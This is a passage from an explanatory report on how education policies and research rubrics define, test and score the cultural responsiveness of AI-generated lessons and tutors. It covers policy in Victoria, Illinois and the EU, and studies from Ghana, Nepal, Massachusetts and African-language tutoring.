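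But the policy doesn't specify who decides what is disrespectful. That judgment will often fall to a teacher. La Trobe University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history* reports that many teachers lack confidence with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander content, which the national curriculum requires them to teach. The university's researchers also warn that generative AI could spread "cultural ignorance and tokenism". The rule against bad imitation doesn't give teachers anything better to use, and the safest way for them to comply is to leave Koorie culture out of their lessons.

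Victoria also bars schools from adopting software if Safer Technologies for Schools (ST4S), a shared assessment program for Australia and New Zealand, has rated it high risk or non-compliant, or if its vendor has declined to take part. This gives vendors a strong reason to cooperate. However, the AI criteria in ST4S's *Pilot of the New AI Module for the ST4S Framework* cover cybersecurity, privacy and online safety, so a tool could pass them with no knowledge of any Australian culture.

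Privacy rules also limit adaptation. Victorian schools must direct staff not to enter students' names or personal histories into generative AI tools. A teacher can still tell an AI lesson-writing tool that the class lives in a fishing town, but shouldn't type in what one child said about a grandfather's boat. The policy therefore makes it easier to adapt lessons to a class or community than to a known individual.

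### Illinois and other American guidance

The Illinois General Assembly's *105 ILCS 5/2-3.118a*, in force since January 2026, required the state's board of education to publish guidance on AI by July 1, 2026. The guidance had to cover how districts can "evaluate and address bias" and how AI products may disadvantage groups such as English learners. The law places no duty on the companies that sell the products. A separate Illinois bill, SB1556, proposed that the board adopt standards, evaluate the AI tools that schools use most and publish the results for districts, but the statute on guidance contains no such program.

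The board sent the guidance to the governor and legislature on June 30 and released it to the public on July 9, about a week after the publication deadline. Illinois Lawyer Now's *ISBE Has Issued 408 Pages of AI Guidance* (2026) notes that, despite its length, the document offers templates and checklists rather than one model policy for districts to adopt. The Illinois State Board of Education's announcement, *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026), emphasizes "informed local decision-making".

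The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026), in its section on multilingual learners, lists "culturally responsive companion resources" among the things that AI might usefully provide, but does not require them. The section also warns of translations that change the meaning, idioms that confuse students, and corrections that flatten a bilingual student's voice. In one suggested activity, a student drafts an idea in Spanish, asks the AI for two possible English sentence openings, chooses one, and explains its meaning aloud to the teacher. Ann Lewis's students similarly wrote in their home language before translating.

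The board is most specific about testing. It recommends that teachers try a tool with "diverse names, dialects, reading levels, and multilingual phrasing" and look for "stereotyping or uneven quality". It also says districts should use samples that reflect their own students and record how the tool fails. These instructions are sensible and resemble the audits that researchers run, but the board doesn't say how many samples to use or how large a difference in quality should count against a product.

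The guidance also has scoring rubrics for deciding whether to adopt a tool. The rubric for administrative tools, such as a chatbot that answers families' questions about enrollment, has a district give 0 to 3 points in each of five areas. The area covering equity, accessibility and rights includes the quality of the tool's output in different languages. A score of 3 requires clear evidence, enforceable commitments and mature monitoring. A tool needs at least 2 in every area for full adoption, but for a pilot the minimum applies only to privacy, security and transparency. A chatbot with weak Polish or Arabic could therefore enter a pilot with a 1 for equity. The scores also measure a vendor's controls and evidence more than the answers families would receive.

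Other American advice is less detailed. GBH's *Massachusetts educators get new guidance for age of AI* (2025) reports that the state's resources caution teachers against treating AI as neutral. That warning is useful, but it leaves teachers to find the problems themselves. The National Education Association (NEA), the largest American teachers' union, adopted a policy statement in 2024 that calls for educators to help choose and evaluate AI tools. The NEA also offers sample policy wording for school boards. A union text does not bind a district or vendor unless a board adopts it or writes it into a contract.

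### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on companies that build educational AI. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which in education are those intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Evaluating learning outcomes includes using the results to steer a student's learning. An essay grader would normally count as high-risk, as would a tutor that scores each answer and uses the score to choose the next task. A tool that only drafts worksheets for teachers normally would not.

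Article 10(4) comes closest to a cultural requirement. Data sets must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. For example, a company might train an essay grader on the work of native English speakers in Ireland and sell it to schools in Finland, where students write English as a foreign language and may have learned different essay conventions. The Irish essays alone would probably not be enough to meet Article 10(4). Under Article 42, regulators presume that a system complies with Article 10(4) if its developer trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting of use.

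Compliance seems at least partly testable. A regulator could inspect the company's records of its data and compare the grader's marks with those of Finnish teachers, separately for Finnish-speaking and Swedish-speaking students. But the Act doesn't specify a measure or a permitted gap, and it leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Many companies also build their products on a language model that someone else trained, and can't inspect the original data. Article 10(6) limits the duty to testing data when a provider develops a system without training a model, but how that applies to a product built on a purchased LLM is debatable. Even full compliance would show only that the grader suits Finnish students' essays, not that its feedback builds on anything those students know.

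These duties do not yet apply. Companies originally had until August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the Act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027, for education and the other listed uses, and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Once the duties apply, a company that breaks them could face a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

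Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use in schools and universities of systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. This would probably rule out the "culturally responsive" tutor described earlier, which monitors a student's face and tone of voice. The Australian parliamentary committee recommended treating emotion detection in schools the same way.

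### Who must act, and who could check

The texts differ in legal force, in who carries the duty, and in whether an outsider could establish that someone had failed to comply.

| Text | Force | Who must act | Could anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO guidance | Advice | Governments, which could then bind AI companies | Only if a government sets thresholds |
| Australian framework | Advice | Mostly unstated; vendors must explain their tools | Not for inclusion or cultural rights |
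| Victorian policy on imitation | Binding on government schools | Schools, through directions to staff and students | Case by case, as a matter of judgment |
| ST4S assessment | Condition for use in Victorian government schools | Vendors and schools | Yes, but the AI criteria do not cover culture |
| Illinois statute | Law | State board of education | Yes, by reading the guidance it published |
| Illinois guidance | Advice | Districts and teachers | Partly; it has scores and test inputs, but no limit for biased output |
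| EU AI Act, Article 10(4) | Law, from December 2027 for education | Companies that provide high-risk systems | Probably, from data records and local results |

None of the texts specifies a measure of cultural responsiveness. Only the Illinois guidance includes a scoring scale, and it rates equity and accessibility in general. The texts that address culture most directly also tend to have the least enforcement. Victoria's policy is an exception, but it focuses on what schools should avoid, with little detail on what good adaptation would be.

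### Vagueness and cost

A rule that tools should be "inclusive" is so broad that very different practices can satisfy it. A school that translates its worksheets and a school that rebuilds its lessons with local families could both claim to follow statement 4.1 of the Australian framework. Defenders of broad principles reply that the technology changes quickly and that details can be added later, as Australia is now doing through its work on product standards. This is partly reasonable, but the standard was still in a pilot more than two years after the framework appeared.

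A better reply is to write narrower requirements. A district could ask a vendor to use its students' currency, or to provide test results for the dialects they speak. Anyone could check whether the vendor had done so. The currency rule would have caught the Bengali problems that used Bangladeshi money for Indian children. Neither rule would have produced the problem about sharing a boat's catch, because writing it took a conversation with parents. Purchasers must therefore choose between rules that are easy to enforce and rules that cover most of what the definitions include, unless expert rubrics can narrow the gap.

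Testing also costs money and time. If a district used 20 AI tools and tried ten tasks on each, with six versions of every task to vary the student's name or dialect, its staff would have 1,200 outputs to read, and more whenever a vendor changed the underlying model. A small district is unlikely to do this well. In a 2024 paper covered by The Educator, Leslie Loble and Kelly Stephens proposed national quality assurance for Australian educational technology, including a check that products are "inclusive of all students". Loble said that 500,000 learning apps were available online, with no independent and comprehensive source of information about their quality.

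Central testing would spread the cost and let schools share the results, as ST4S already does for security. It would be better suited to checking, for example, whether an AI grader treats dialects fairly than to judging whether a lesson fits a particular town, which takes local knowledge. Teachers and families would still have to make that judgment, and a requirement that ignores the time it takes will probably produce paperwork instead of careful review.

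### The American dispute over race and diversity

In the United States, a public school that adapted its teaching to each student's race could be breaking the law. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause limits when government can classify people by race, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Opponents of diversity programs argue that the same principle applies throughout education. On this view, an AI tutor discriminates if it gives Black students different examples or feedback because they are Black, whatever its designers intended.

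The US Department of Education adopted a broad version of the argument in a letter of February 14, 2025, and threatened schools' federal funding. The letter objected even to schools inferring students' race from essays or other cues and favoring some students on that basis. The NEA and other groups sued, and in April 2025 federal judges blocked the letter's enforcement in whole or in part. In August a federal judge in Maryland struck it down in a case brought by another union, the American Federation of Teachers, finding that the department had not followed the required procedures. The department dropped its appeal in January 2026. These cases did not change Title VI or decide when an AI system may take a student's race into account.

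Supporters of culturally responsive teaching can reply that most of it doesn't require anyone to classify students by race. A whole class can work on the boat problem, whatever the children's ancestry. Students can choose a topic, or set a slider for local content, without the software recording their ethnicity. Language support has its own firm legal basis. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court held that San Francisco's schools had violated Title VI by giving many Chinese-speaking students no help with English.

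These replies work well for adaptation to language, place and interests, but they are weaker for a system that infers race from a name or dialect and then changes what it teaches. Many supporters of cultural responsiveness would also object to that system, because it guesses who a student is instead of finding out. The definitions discussed earlier that explicitly mention race need the most care. A school can follow Nyaaba and colleagues' tenet on race and ethnicity by giving every student a wider range of material, but it takes a much greater legal risk if it uses students' race to decide which material each one gets.

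Federal policy has also weakened one legal reason for bias testing. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. Illinois still advises districts to look for disparate impact in AI tools, and the federal changes don't stop districts from doing so, but a district that finds a problem now has less reason to expect federal pressure to fix it.

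Critics on both sides fear that purchasing will become a political contest. A July 2025 executive order called for federal agencies to use language models that do not favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order does not apply to school districts, but companies often sell the same models to agencies and districts. State policies differ. Texas banned DEI duties in school districts in 2025. Mississippi passed its own restrictions that year, and a federal judge blocked parts of them in August. Illinois adopted culturally responsive teaching standards for its teacher-training programs in 2021.

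A vendor that sells in both Texas and Illinois could let districts turn on lessons about local injustice, or save money by leaving them out everywhere. Leaving them out would remove what Ladson-Billings and WestEd consider essential. One reply is that buying textbooks has always involved political choices, and that stating them openly is better than accepting a model's defaults. Another is to limit purchasing rules to qualities with wider support, such as sound translation and equally good feedback for speakers of different dialects, and leave the more contested lessons to local boards and teachers. That would make the rules easier to defend in court and at elections, but a product could then comply without fully meeting any of the three definitions.

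## Scoring AI lessons and tutoring with rubrics

Judging whether a lesson draws on what students know is harder than checking whether a worksheet uses the right currency, because people have to read the lesson and agree on what to look for. A rubric lists the agreed criteria and describes what earns each score. Researchers have recently applied rubrics to AI-written lessons in Ghana and Massachusetts, and to AI tutoring for Nepal's school curriculum and ten African languages. The scores are informative, but they depend heavily on what each rubric counts as cultural and on who does the scoring.

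### From an idea to a number

Rubric designers first choose domains, the broad parts of the idea that the rubric will cover, usually from an existing theory. *Transforming Culturally Responsive Practice Through the Use of Rubrics* (Means and O'Shea, 2025) describes four rubrics that schools can use to assess themselves. All four follow New York's framework for culturally responsive-sustaining education and cover a welcoming environment, rigorous instruction, inclusive curriculum and assessment, and teachers' professional learning. The choice of domains matters because a lesson can't lose points for something the rubric leaves out. For example, a rubric built only on the five tenets that Nyaaba, Zhai and Faison proposed would have no points for critical consciousness.

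Each domain then needs items, which are specific statements that a judge can check. "Uses a practice that students' families would recognize" is a better item than "Respects local culture", which is too vague, but judges still need a description of what earns a 0, 1, 2 or 3. Among the fractions problems from Kakdwip, a problem might earn a 1 if it only replaces brownies with a local sweet, and a 3 if children can solve it with what they know about sharing a boat's catch.

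People from the culture can help write the items, but the results depend heavily on what the designers ask them. In *A Practical Approach in Co-Designing Culturally Responsive Mathematics Assessments*, Hamdani, Vo and Julien report several rounds of work on American test questions. In one round, they asked high school students to name something unique about their culture or something they were proud of, as well as a social inequity in their community. The answers focused heavily on food and clothing. The researchers got more usable material when they rewrote their prompts around Gay's account of culturally responsive teaching. A rubric writer who asks broadly about "culture" could similarly end up with a list of items about food.

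Raters then practice on sample lessons, compare their scores and settle disputes about the wording. After that, at least two of them should score the same material without consulting each other, so that researchers can measure inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical scores, but it can mislead when one score is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

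Here $p_o$ is the share of scores that match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match if each rater kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters each pass 95 percent of a tutor's replies and agree on 92 percent of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent, so kappa is 0.015/0.095, or about 0.16. Each rater failed five replies in every hundred, but they failed only one in common. When a scale has several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 3.

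Evaluators usually combine a rubric's items by averaging their scores, so a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another. The Illinois guidance is stricter about full adoption, which requires a minimum score in every area.

### Four lessons from Ghana

The most detailed of the recent rubrics has 25 items and was used in *Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues, 2025). The study had four experts in STEAM (science, technology, engineering, arts and mathematics), each with more than five years' experience in their subject, a background in teacher education, and knowledge of Ghanaian languages and classrooms. Each expert chose an official lesson plan from Ghana's National Council for Curriculum and Assessment. The experts then wrote new lessons on the same topics using the Culturally Responsive Lesson Planner,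 a customized version of ChatGPT that prompts teachers for local details.

The mathematics and science lessons were for the fourth year of primary school. The first covered word problems with whole numbers, and the second covered cycles in nature, such as the water cycle. The computing and arts lessons were for junior high school. The computing lesson, on information security, explained confidentiality through the PINs that people use for mobile money, with phrases in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. The arts lesson, on design, used weaving, pottery and engraved calabashes from the Dagaare-speaking northwest.

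The rubric has five items in each of five domains. Bias awareness includes avoiding stereotypes and being sensitive to historical injustice. Cultural representation includes affirming diverse identities, and contextual relevance includes reflecting local realities. Linguistic responsiveness includes support for local languages, and teacher agency includes how easily teachers can customize the lesson. Nyaaba and colleagues describe a scale from 0 (not evident) to 3 (strongly evident), but the published scores run from 0 to 4, and 39 of the 100 are 4s. It is therefore unclear whether a 3 is the top score or one below it. The domains' ranking should still hold if all four experts used the same scale.

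| Domain | Mathematics | Science | Computing | Creative arts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher agency | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.60 |
| Contextual relevance | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.40 |
| Bias awareness | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.05 |
| Linguistic responsiveness | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.05 |
| Cultural representation | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.25 |

The lessons scored highest on teacher agency, the domain that has the least to do with culture. Almost any draft that a teacher can edit would do well on it. Only two items, alignment with the curriculum and support for creative lesson design, got a 4 for every lesson, and a lesson could achieve both without any local content. The lowest averages were for challenging monocultural norms (1.75, with a 0 for the mathematics lesson), affirming diverse identities (2.0) and sensitivity to historical injustice (2.0). These three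 items are the closest to Ladson-Billings's critical consciousness, the part of the idea that she found teachers most often left out.

In their written comments, the experts preferred the AI lessons in most respects. They found the official plans generic and praised the AI lessons for clearer objectives, more activities, and cheap, locally available materials. But one expert wrote of the AI lessons that "most of the translations are not accurate", and another pointed out that a lesson in one local language still excludes students who speak another. The experts also warned of possible gender stereotypes and Eurocentric examples, and thought the official plans dealt more deliberately with national priorities such as inclusion and sustainability.

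The comment about translation is hard to reconcile with the scores, because the item for translation and multilingual support averaged 3.75, among the highest on the rubric. Perhaps the experts gave credit for including a local language, whether or not the translations were right. If so, a lesson that taught children wrong words could still score well on this item.

The study's design also limits what can be concluded from the scores. The experts scored lessons they had prompted themselves, so they were partly judging local details they had supplied. Nyaaba and colleagues report scores only for the AI lessons, so the comparison with the official plans rests on the written comments. Each lesson has one whole-number score per item, which suggests that a single expert rated it. Without a second rater, nobody can tell whether the mathematics lesson was weaker than the arts lesson or the mathematics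 expert was stricter. The researchers call the rubric "validated" but do not show how it was validated, and they report no measure of agreement. They acknowledge that the panel was small and that nobody taught the lessons to a class.

### Credit for a local name

A rubric can give the same credit for mentioning a local place as for using local knowledge, or it can distinguish between them. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, the April 2026 study of Nepal's curriculum, gives both the same credit. The researchers took science and mathematics questions for grades 5 to 10 from approved Nepali textbooks and put them to four models in English. People who knew the curriculum then marked each reply pass or fail on seven criteria. A reply passed on "contextual relevance" if its examples related to Nepal, for instance through local geography, plants or culture,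 and failed if they were generic or Western.

| Model | Contextual relevance | Clarity | Correct solution | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 90.6% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 90.1% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 77.5% | 95.1% | 90.8% |

Kimi K2 did worst in fifth-grade mathematics, where only 61 percent of its replies passed on relevance. Its failures included references to US dollars, Western holidays and snow in tropical settings. Kimi K2 was developed in China, so a model from an Asian developer evidently isn't necessarily familiar with every Asian country. All four developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

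The high scores show that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely used foreign examples, but they don't show that the models could teach through Nepali life. The researchers' illustration of a relevant example is buying *momos* (dumplings) in Kathmandu, a surface adaptation that would earn the same pass as a problem built on how Nepali farmers share irrigation water. Some test questions also contained local details, such as plants of the Terai, Nepal's southern plains, in a question about photosynthesis and Nepali rupees in one about loan interest. A model could pass these questions by repeating those details. The rule can also be too strict. An explanation of levers that used a seesaw might fail as generic, although Nepali children may know seesaws well.

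James Banks, an American scholar of multicultural education, developed a scale that does separate mention from use. It has four levels, which the teaching of American westward expansion can illustrate:

- **Contributions:** the class hears about a few notable people or holidays, such as Sacagawea, the Shoshone woman who accompanied the Lewis and Clark expedition.
- **Additive:** the teacher adds material on Chinese railroad workers, but the main story is still about settlers and wagon trains.
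- **Transformation:** students study the period as different groups experienced it, including the Indigenous peoples who lost their land.
- **Social action:** students use what they have learned to take on a present-day problem.

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) applied Banks's levels to American civics lessons. In August 2024 they had ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot write lesson plans for the 53 standards in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. They had first asked ten local history teachers how they would word such a request. Most gave short, broad prompts, so the researchers asked each chatbot for "a lesson plan" on each standard and then for "a highly interactive lesson plan". The chatbots produced 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

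An activity received a code only if it included a specific example of diverse history or experience, so the words "civil rights" alone were not enough. About 94 percent of the activities received no code. The researchers' breakdown of the rest lists 67 activities from ChatGPT, 41 from Gemini and 34 from Copilot. Of these 142 activities, 137 were additive, four were at the contributions level, one was transformative and none reached social action. A typical additive activity gave small groups different protests to study, such as the 1963 March on Washington and the 2017 Women's March, with no guidance on how the protesters saw them. A ChatGPT plan on political courage discussed Abraham Lincoln's and John F. Kennedy's positions on civil rights but mentioned no Black civil rights leaders.

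Even the one transformative activity is debatable. Gemini suggested that students consider future directions for civil rights activism and policy. This has students think about change, but it doesn't present events from the viewpoint of a group that the usual story leaves out, as Trust and colleagues' definition of the level requires. Only about 10 percent of the activities had students analyze, evaluate or create anything, so the plans would also do poorly under definitions that include high academic expectations.

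The 94 percent figure should be read with care because the researchers coded each activity separately, so a plan's opening question and closing summary count as two activities without diverse content even if the main task between them has plenty. Gemini also produced no plans for seven standards, including those on elections and political protest, where such content might have been more likely. The researchers did not code any lessons written by teachers, so the study can't show whether the chatbots did worse than teachers. It does show what a teacher was likely to get from a short request in 2024. Repeating the study with current models, and with prompts that ask for several perspectives, would show how much of the problem remains.

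Banks's levels are also narrower than cultural responsiveness because they measure whose history a lesson includes and how deeply, but not whether the lesson fits its students. A transformative lesson on Chinese railroad workers would get the same code in a school with many Chinese American students as in a school with none. The levels are harder to apply to mathematics, though a similar scale could rank the Kakdwip problems, with the local sweet near the bottom and the questions about fair shares at the top.

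### Who does the scoring

A detailed scale is of little use if the raters can't recognize what it describes. The four experts in Ghana had relevant knowledge, but they couldn't judge all of the country's dozens of languages. The graders in the Nepal study knew the national curriculum, but that doesn't mean they knew how children live in each part of the country. A grader from Kathmandu might pass the *momo* example without wondering how familiar it is to a child in the Terai. The researchers argue that pass-or-fail criteria make graders' decisions more consistent, but they don't report how many graders there were or how often the graders agreed. Most of the replies passed, so even a high rate of raw agreement could be largely due to chance.

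Trust and colleagues coded the plans by consensus. All four researchers coded the first 12 together, then two coded the full set and the other two checked the results. They discussed discrepancies until they agreed. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but the checkers could see the earlier codes, so it can't show how often independent coders would have chosen the same ones.

Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, trained two fairly small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to teach English speakers the basics of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. They used GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. It read each question and answer and gave 1, 3, 5 or 7 points on each of four criteria. Three of the criteria were whether the tutor did what the learner asked, how completely it taught the point, and how well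 the reply read.

The fourth criterion was "linguistic and cultural accuracy". The judge's instructions require flawless language with relevant cultural nuances, such as the right Amharic honorifics, for a 7. A 5 allows very minor slips and phrasing that sounds like a textbook. A 3 is for several errors, or literal translations that would be socially awkward. A 1 is for errors that distort the meaning, cultural insensitivity or invented grammar. Before the extra training, both models scored lowest on this criterion. Gemma-3-12B scored 48 percent and Llama-3-8B 43 percent, compared with 71 and 72 percent for following the learner's request.

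The criterion gives a single score for language and cultural judgment, though a reply can be strong in one and weak in the other. A tutor might give a grammatically perfect greeting that is far too casual for an elder. The language would deserve a 7 and the cultural judgment perhaps a 3, but the judge must choose one number. "Cultural" also refers here to the culture of the language being taught. An English speaker learning Yoruba could receive a reply worth 7 points that used nothing from the learner's own life. That may be appropriate for a language course, but it means the score measures cultural accuracy rather than culturally responsive teaching.

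The scores also depend on the judge's own knowledge, because its instructions include no correct answer for comparison. Belay and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because GPT models had led a benchmark of African languages. They had native speakers score 100 samples in each language. The speakers generally gave higher scores than the judge, especially for teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, and the gaps were larger for some languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers suggest that the judge undervalues good answers. The speakers might also have been lenient, or have inferred what the tutor meant. Comparing average scores can't show why the scores differed, because two judges can have similar averages while disagreeing about which replies are good.

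Hamdani and colleagues use what they call authenticity reviews, in which people from the groups that a test question represents check it before use. Independent experts also review the question separately. A similar check on the Ghanaian lessons, by Dagbani and Dagaare speakers who had not written the prompts, might have caught the bad translations and led to a more realistic score on the translation item.

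### What an average can hide

The mathematics lesson in Ghana averages 2.64 over all 25 items, which looks moderate on a scale that apparently goes up to 4. Its average for cultural representation is less than half of that. Its 3.6 for teacher agency raises the overall average, which would be 2.4 without that domain. A school that saw only the overall average might choose the lesson without knowing that the expert who scored it gave it a 1 for accurate and respectful portrayal. Averaging across subjects also hides the problem, because the 2.25 for cultural representation combines a strong arts lesson with a very weak mathematics lesson.

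In the Nepal study, contextual relevance makes up one-seventh of each model's overall score. If all of GPT-4o's replies had failed on relevance and its other results had stayed the same, it would still have scored about 84 percent overall. Another seventh comes from avoiding harmful content, on which all four models scored 100 percent, so this criterion raises every total but doesn't distinguish between the models.

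The language tutors' overall averages also obscure their results for language and culture. Before training, Llama-3-8B averaged 58.5 percent over the four criteria but only 43 percent for linguistic and cultural accuracy. Even the 43 percent is inflated, because the researchers' conversion turns the lowest possible score, 1 out of 7, into 25 percent. On the original scale, Llama averaged 2.42 for this criterion, which is below the level that describes several errors. After training, the judge's overall average rose from 58.5 to 69.9 percent for Llama and from 59.9 to 65.9 percent for Gemma, but these averages don't show how much of the improvement was in language and culture.

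An obvious remedy is to report each domain separately and require a minimum score in the most important ones. This works only if the domain scores are reliable. Five items scored by one rater are a weak basis for rejecting a lesson, because a stricter or more generous rater could easily change whether it passes. The total is usually more stable because it includes more items, which is partly why people like to use it, but that stability doesn't help if the total measures the wrong mixture of things.

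### How researchers could validate a rubric

The studies in Ghana, Nepal and Massachusetts did not test construct validity, or whether a measure captures the quality it is named after. Researchers who build rubrics for whole schools have more developed plans to test it. CPRE, an education policy research consortium with a base at the University of Pennsylvania, set out to analyze the reliability, predictive validity and generalizability of its tools for culturally responsive schooling. *Validating Rubrics Measuring School Cultural Responsiveness* (2025) covers tests of the basic statistical properties of such rubrics. In *Recruiting Schools for a Rubric Validation Study*, Watson and Supovitz (2025) explain that the design combines the views of school leaders, teachers, students and parents, so each school had to provide participants from all four groups. The same steps would work for rubrics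 that score AI lessons.

Reliability would come first, and it requires several raters for each lesson. If $\sigma_L^2$ is the variation in scores that comes from real differences between lessons, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variation that comes from raters' inconsistency, then the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_R^2/k}$$

If the two sources of variation are equally large, one rater gives a reliability of 0.5, and four raters give 0.8. A study with one rater per lesson can't estimate either quantity. A model's lessons also vary between attempts, so researchers would need several lessons from each prompt as well as several raters.

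Next, they could check whether the domains are distinct by using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which items' scores tend to rise and fall together. A rubric with five planned domains might turn out to measure only two things, perhaps general lesson quality and political content. Separate scores for all five would then suggest more precision than the rubric has. The analysis needs many more lessons than the four from Ghana, and people who know the subject need to interpret the results. An item about countering stereotypes might fit none of the statistical groups and still be worth keeping, because stereotypes harm students whether or not the item's scores vary with others on the rubric.

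A more direct test would use lessons that differ in known ways. Researchers could give raters the translated, surface-adapted and catch-sharing versions of the fractions problem without saying who wrote each one or how it was adapted. A valid rubric should score the catch-sharing version clearly above the surface-adapted one. Another version could keep the sweets and add the names of three nearby villages. If the score rose much, the rubric would be giving credit for place names. The test takes little work, and anyone who publishes a rubric for AI lessons could run it before scoring any models.

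Predictive validity is harder to establish because it depends on what happens after the scoring, such as whether students participate more in, or learn more from, higher-scoring lessons. When a behavior is rare, as with Banks's social action level, which hardly any of the civics plans reached, scores vary too little to be linked to any outcome, and researchers can't check whether the rubric works equally well for different groups of students.

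Comparing the four groups of people that Watson and Supovitz describe could be the most revealing step, though it may not produce a single answer. Parents in Kakdwip might like the problem about sharing the catch because it respects their work, or object to it because it discusses their pay in front of the neighbors' children. Their children might prefer a problem about cricket. If teachers gave the lesson a 3 and parents gave it a 1, more training for the raters would not remove the disagreement, and the designers would have to decide whose judgment the score should represent.

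## Automated measures of whose perspectives appear

Expert rubrics require people to read every lesson, which limits how many lessons a study can cover. Automated measures instead use a program, often a language model, to label or count cultural content in hundreds or thousands of texts. Researchers have used them to count the cultural perspectives in chatbots' answers and to score the questions in a well-known test of chatbots' factual knowledge. The meaning of the resulting numbers depends on what the program counted as cultural.

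### Counting perspectives in answers

*Towards Inclusive Educational AI* (2025) audits language models for cultural bias in education. Its standard is *multiplexity*, an idea with roots in Islamic and other traditions of thought. A multiplex answer presents several worldviews side by side and draws on moral and religious traditions as well as empirical science, whereas a "uniplex" answer treats one worldview as the only legitimate one. The audit therefore checks whether answers include multiple views, regardless of who the student is.

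The 2025 audit focused on education. *WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, applied the procedure to 175 broader questions, 25 in each of seven areas, including ethics, religion, history and technology. One is whether countries should get back artifacts taken from them in colonial times. OpenAI's o1 model drafted the questions, a language model checked them, and two human experts made the final decisions. The questions have no answer key because the researchers wanted to see which perspectives a model would include unprompted.

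Each answer goes to GPT-4o, which has a fixed list of cultural perspectives and labels the passages that mention or imply one of them. A program then counts the labels. If $R_i$ is the number of references to perspective $i$, the Perspectives Distribution Score (PDS) is that perspective's share of all the references:

$$P_i=\frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}$$

To summarize the shares in one number, the researchers use Shannon entropy, which Suchdev and Lovato applied to names and foods, and divide it by its highest possible value:

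$$S=\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i\log P_i}{\log n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of perspectives on the list. $S$ is 0 when all the references belong to one perspective, and 1 when every perspective has an equal share.

Suppose a student asks how algebra developed, and the list of perspectives has eight entries. GPT-4o finds ten references in the answer: eight Western, one Islamic and one Chinese. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other five are 0. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639. Dividing by log 8, which is 2.079, gives an $S$ of 0.31. An answer with four references to Western mathematics and two each to Islamic, Indian and Chinese mathematics would score 0.64.

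$S$ doesn't depend on which perspective has which share. An answer with eight Islamic references, one Western and one Chinese would also score 0.31, although the history it presented would be very different. Finding out whose perspectives appear requires looking at the shares themselves. $S$ also depends on how the list divides perspectives. If the researchers split "Western" into British and French, and the eight Western references divided equally between them, the original answer's score would rise from 0.31 to 0.54.

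### One model, a new prompt, and a team of agents

The researchers compared three versions. In the baseline version, they told the models only to answer accurately. In the prompted version, they explained multiplexity and told the models to answer as a critical social scientist who respects diverse traditions. The multi-agent version used several copies of GPT-4o, each with its own cultural persona. The "Islamic Agent", for example, had instructions to refer to the Quran, the Hadith and scholars such as Al-Ghazali in historical, philosophical or ethical discussions. Another agent combined the answers into one.

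In the 2025 audit, the entropy score rose from 3.25 percent at baseline to 98 percent with the multi-agent system. In the follow-up, eight models averaged 13 percent at baseline and 26 percent with the multiplexity prompt, while the multi-agent system scored 94 percent. The prompt helped some models much more than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 56 percent, so the other seven must have averaged about 22 percent. Western references dominated the cultural references in the baseline answers. This was true even of Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, which referred to Islamic culture only slightly more than the others did. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

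GPT-4o also judged whether each answer was positive, neutral or negative toward the cultures it mentioned. At baseline, neutral judgments were at least as common as positive ones, and a few were negative. With the multi-agent system, 67.7 percent were positive in the follow-up, and none were negative in the 2025 audit. Mushtaq and colleagues count this as an improvement because they think a neutral tone may mean that the model treats a culture as unimportant. That assumption is questionable in teaching, because a history lesson can describe a practice neutrally out of fairness, and a class can debate whether a boat's owner takes too much of the catch without praising the local custom.

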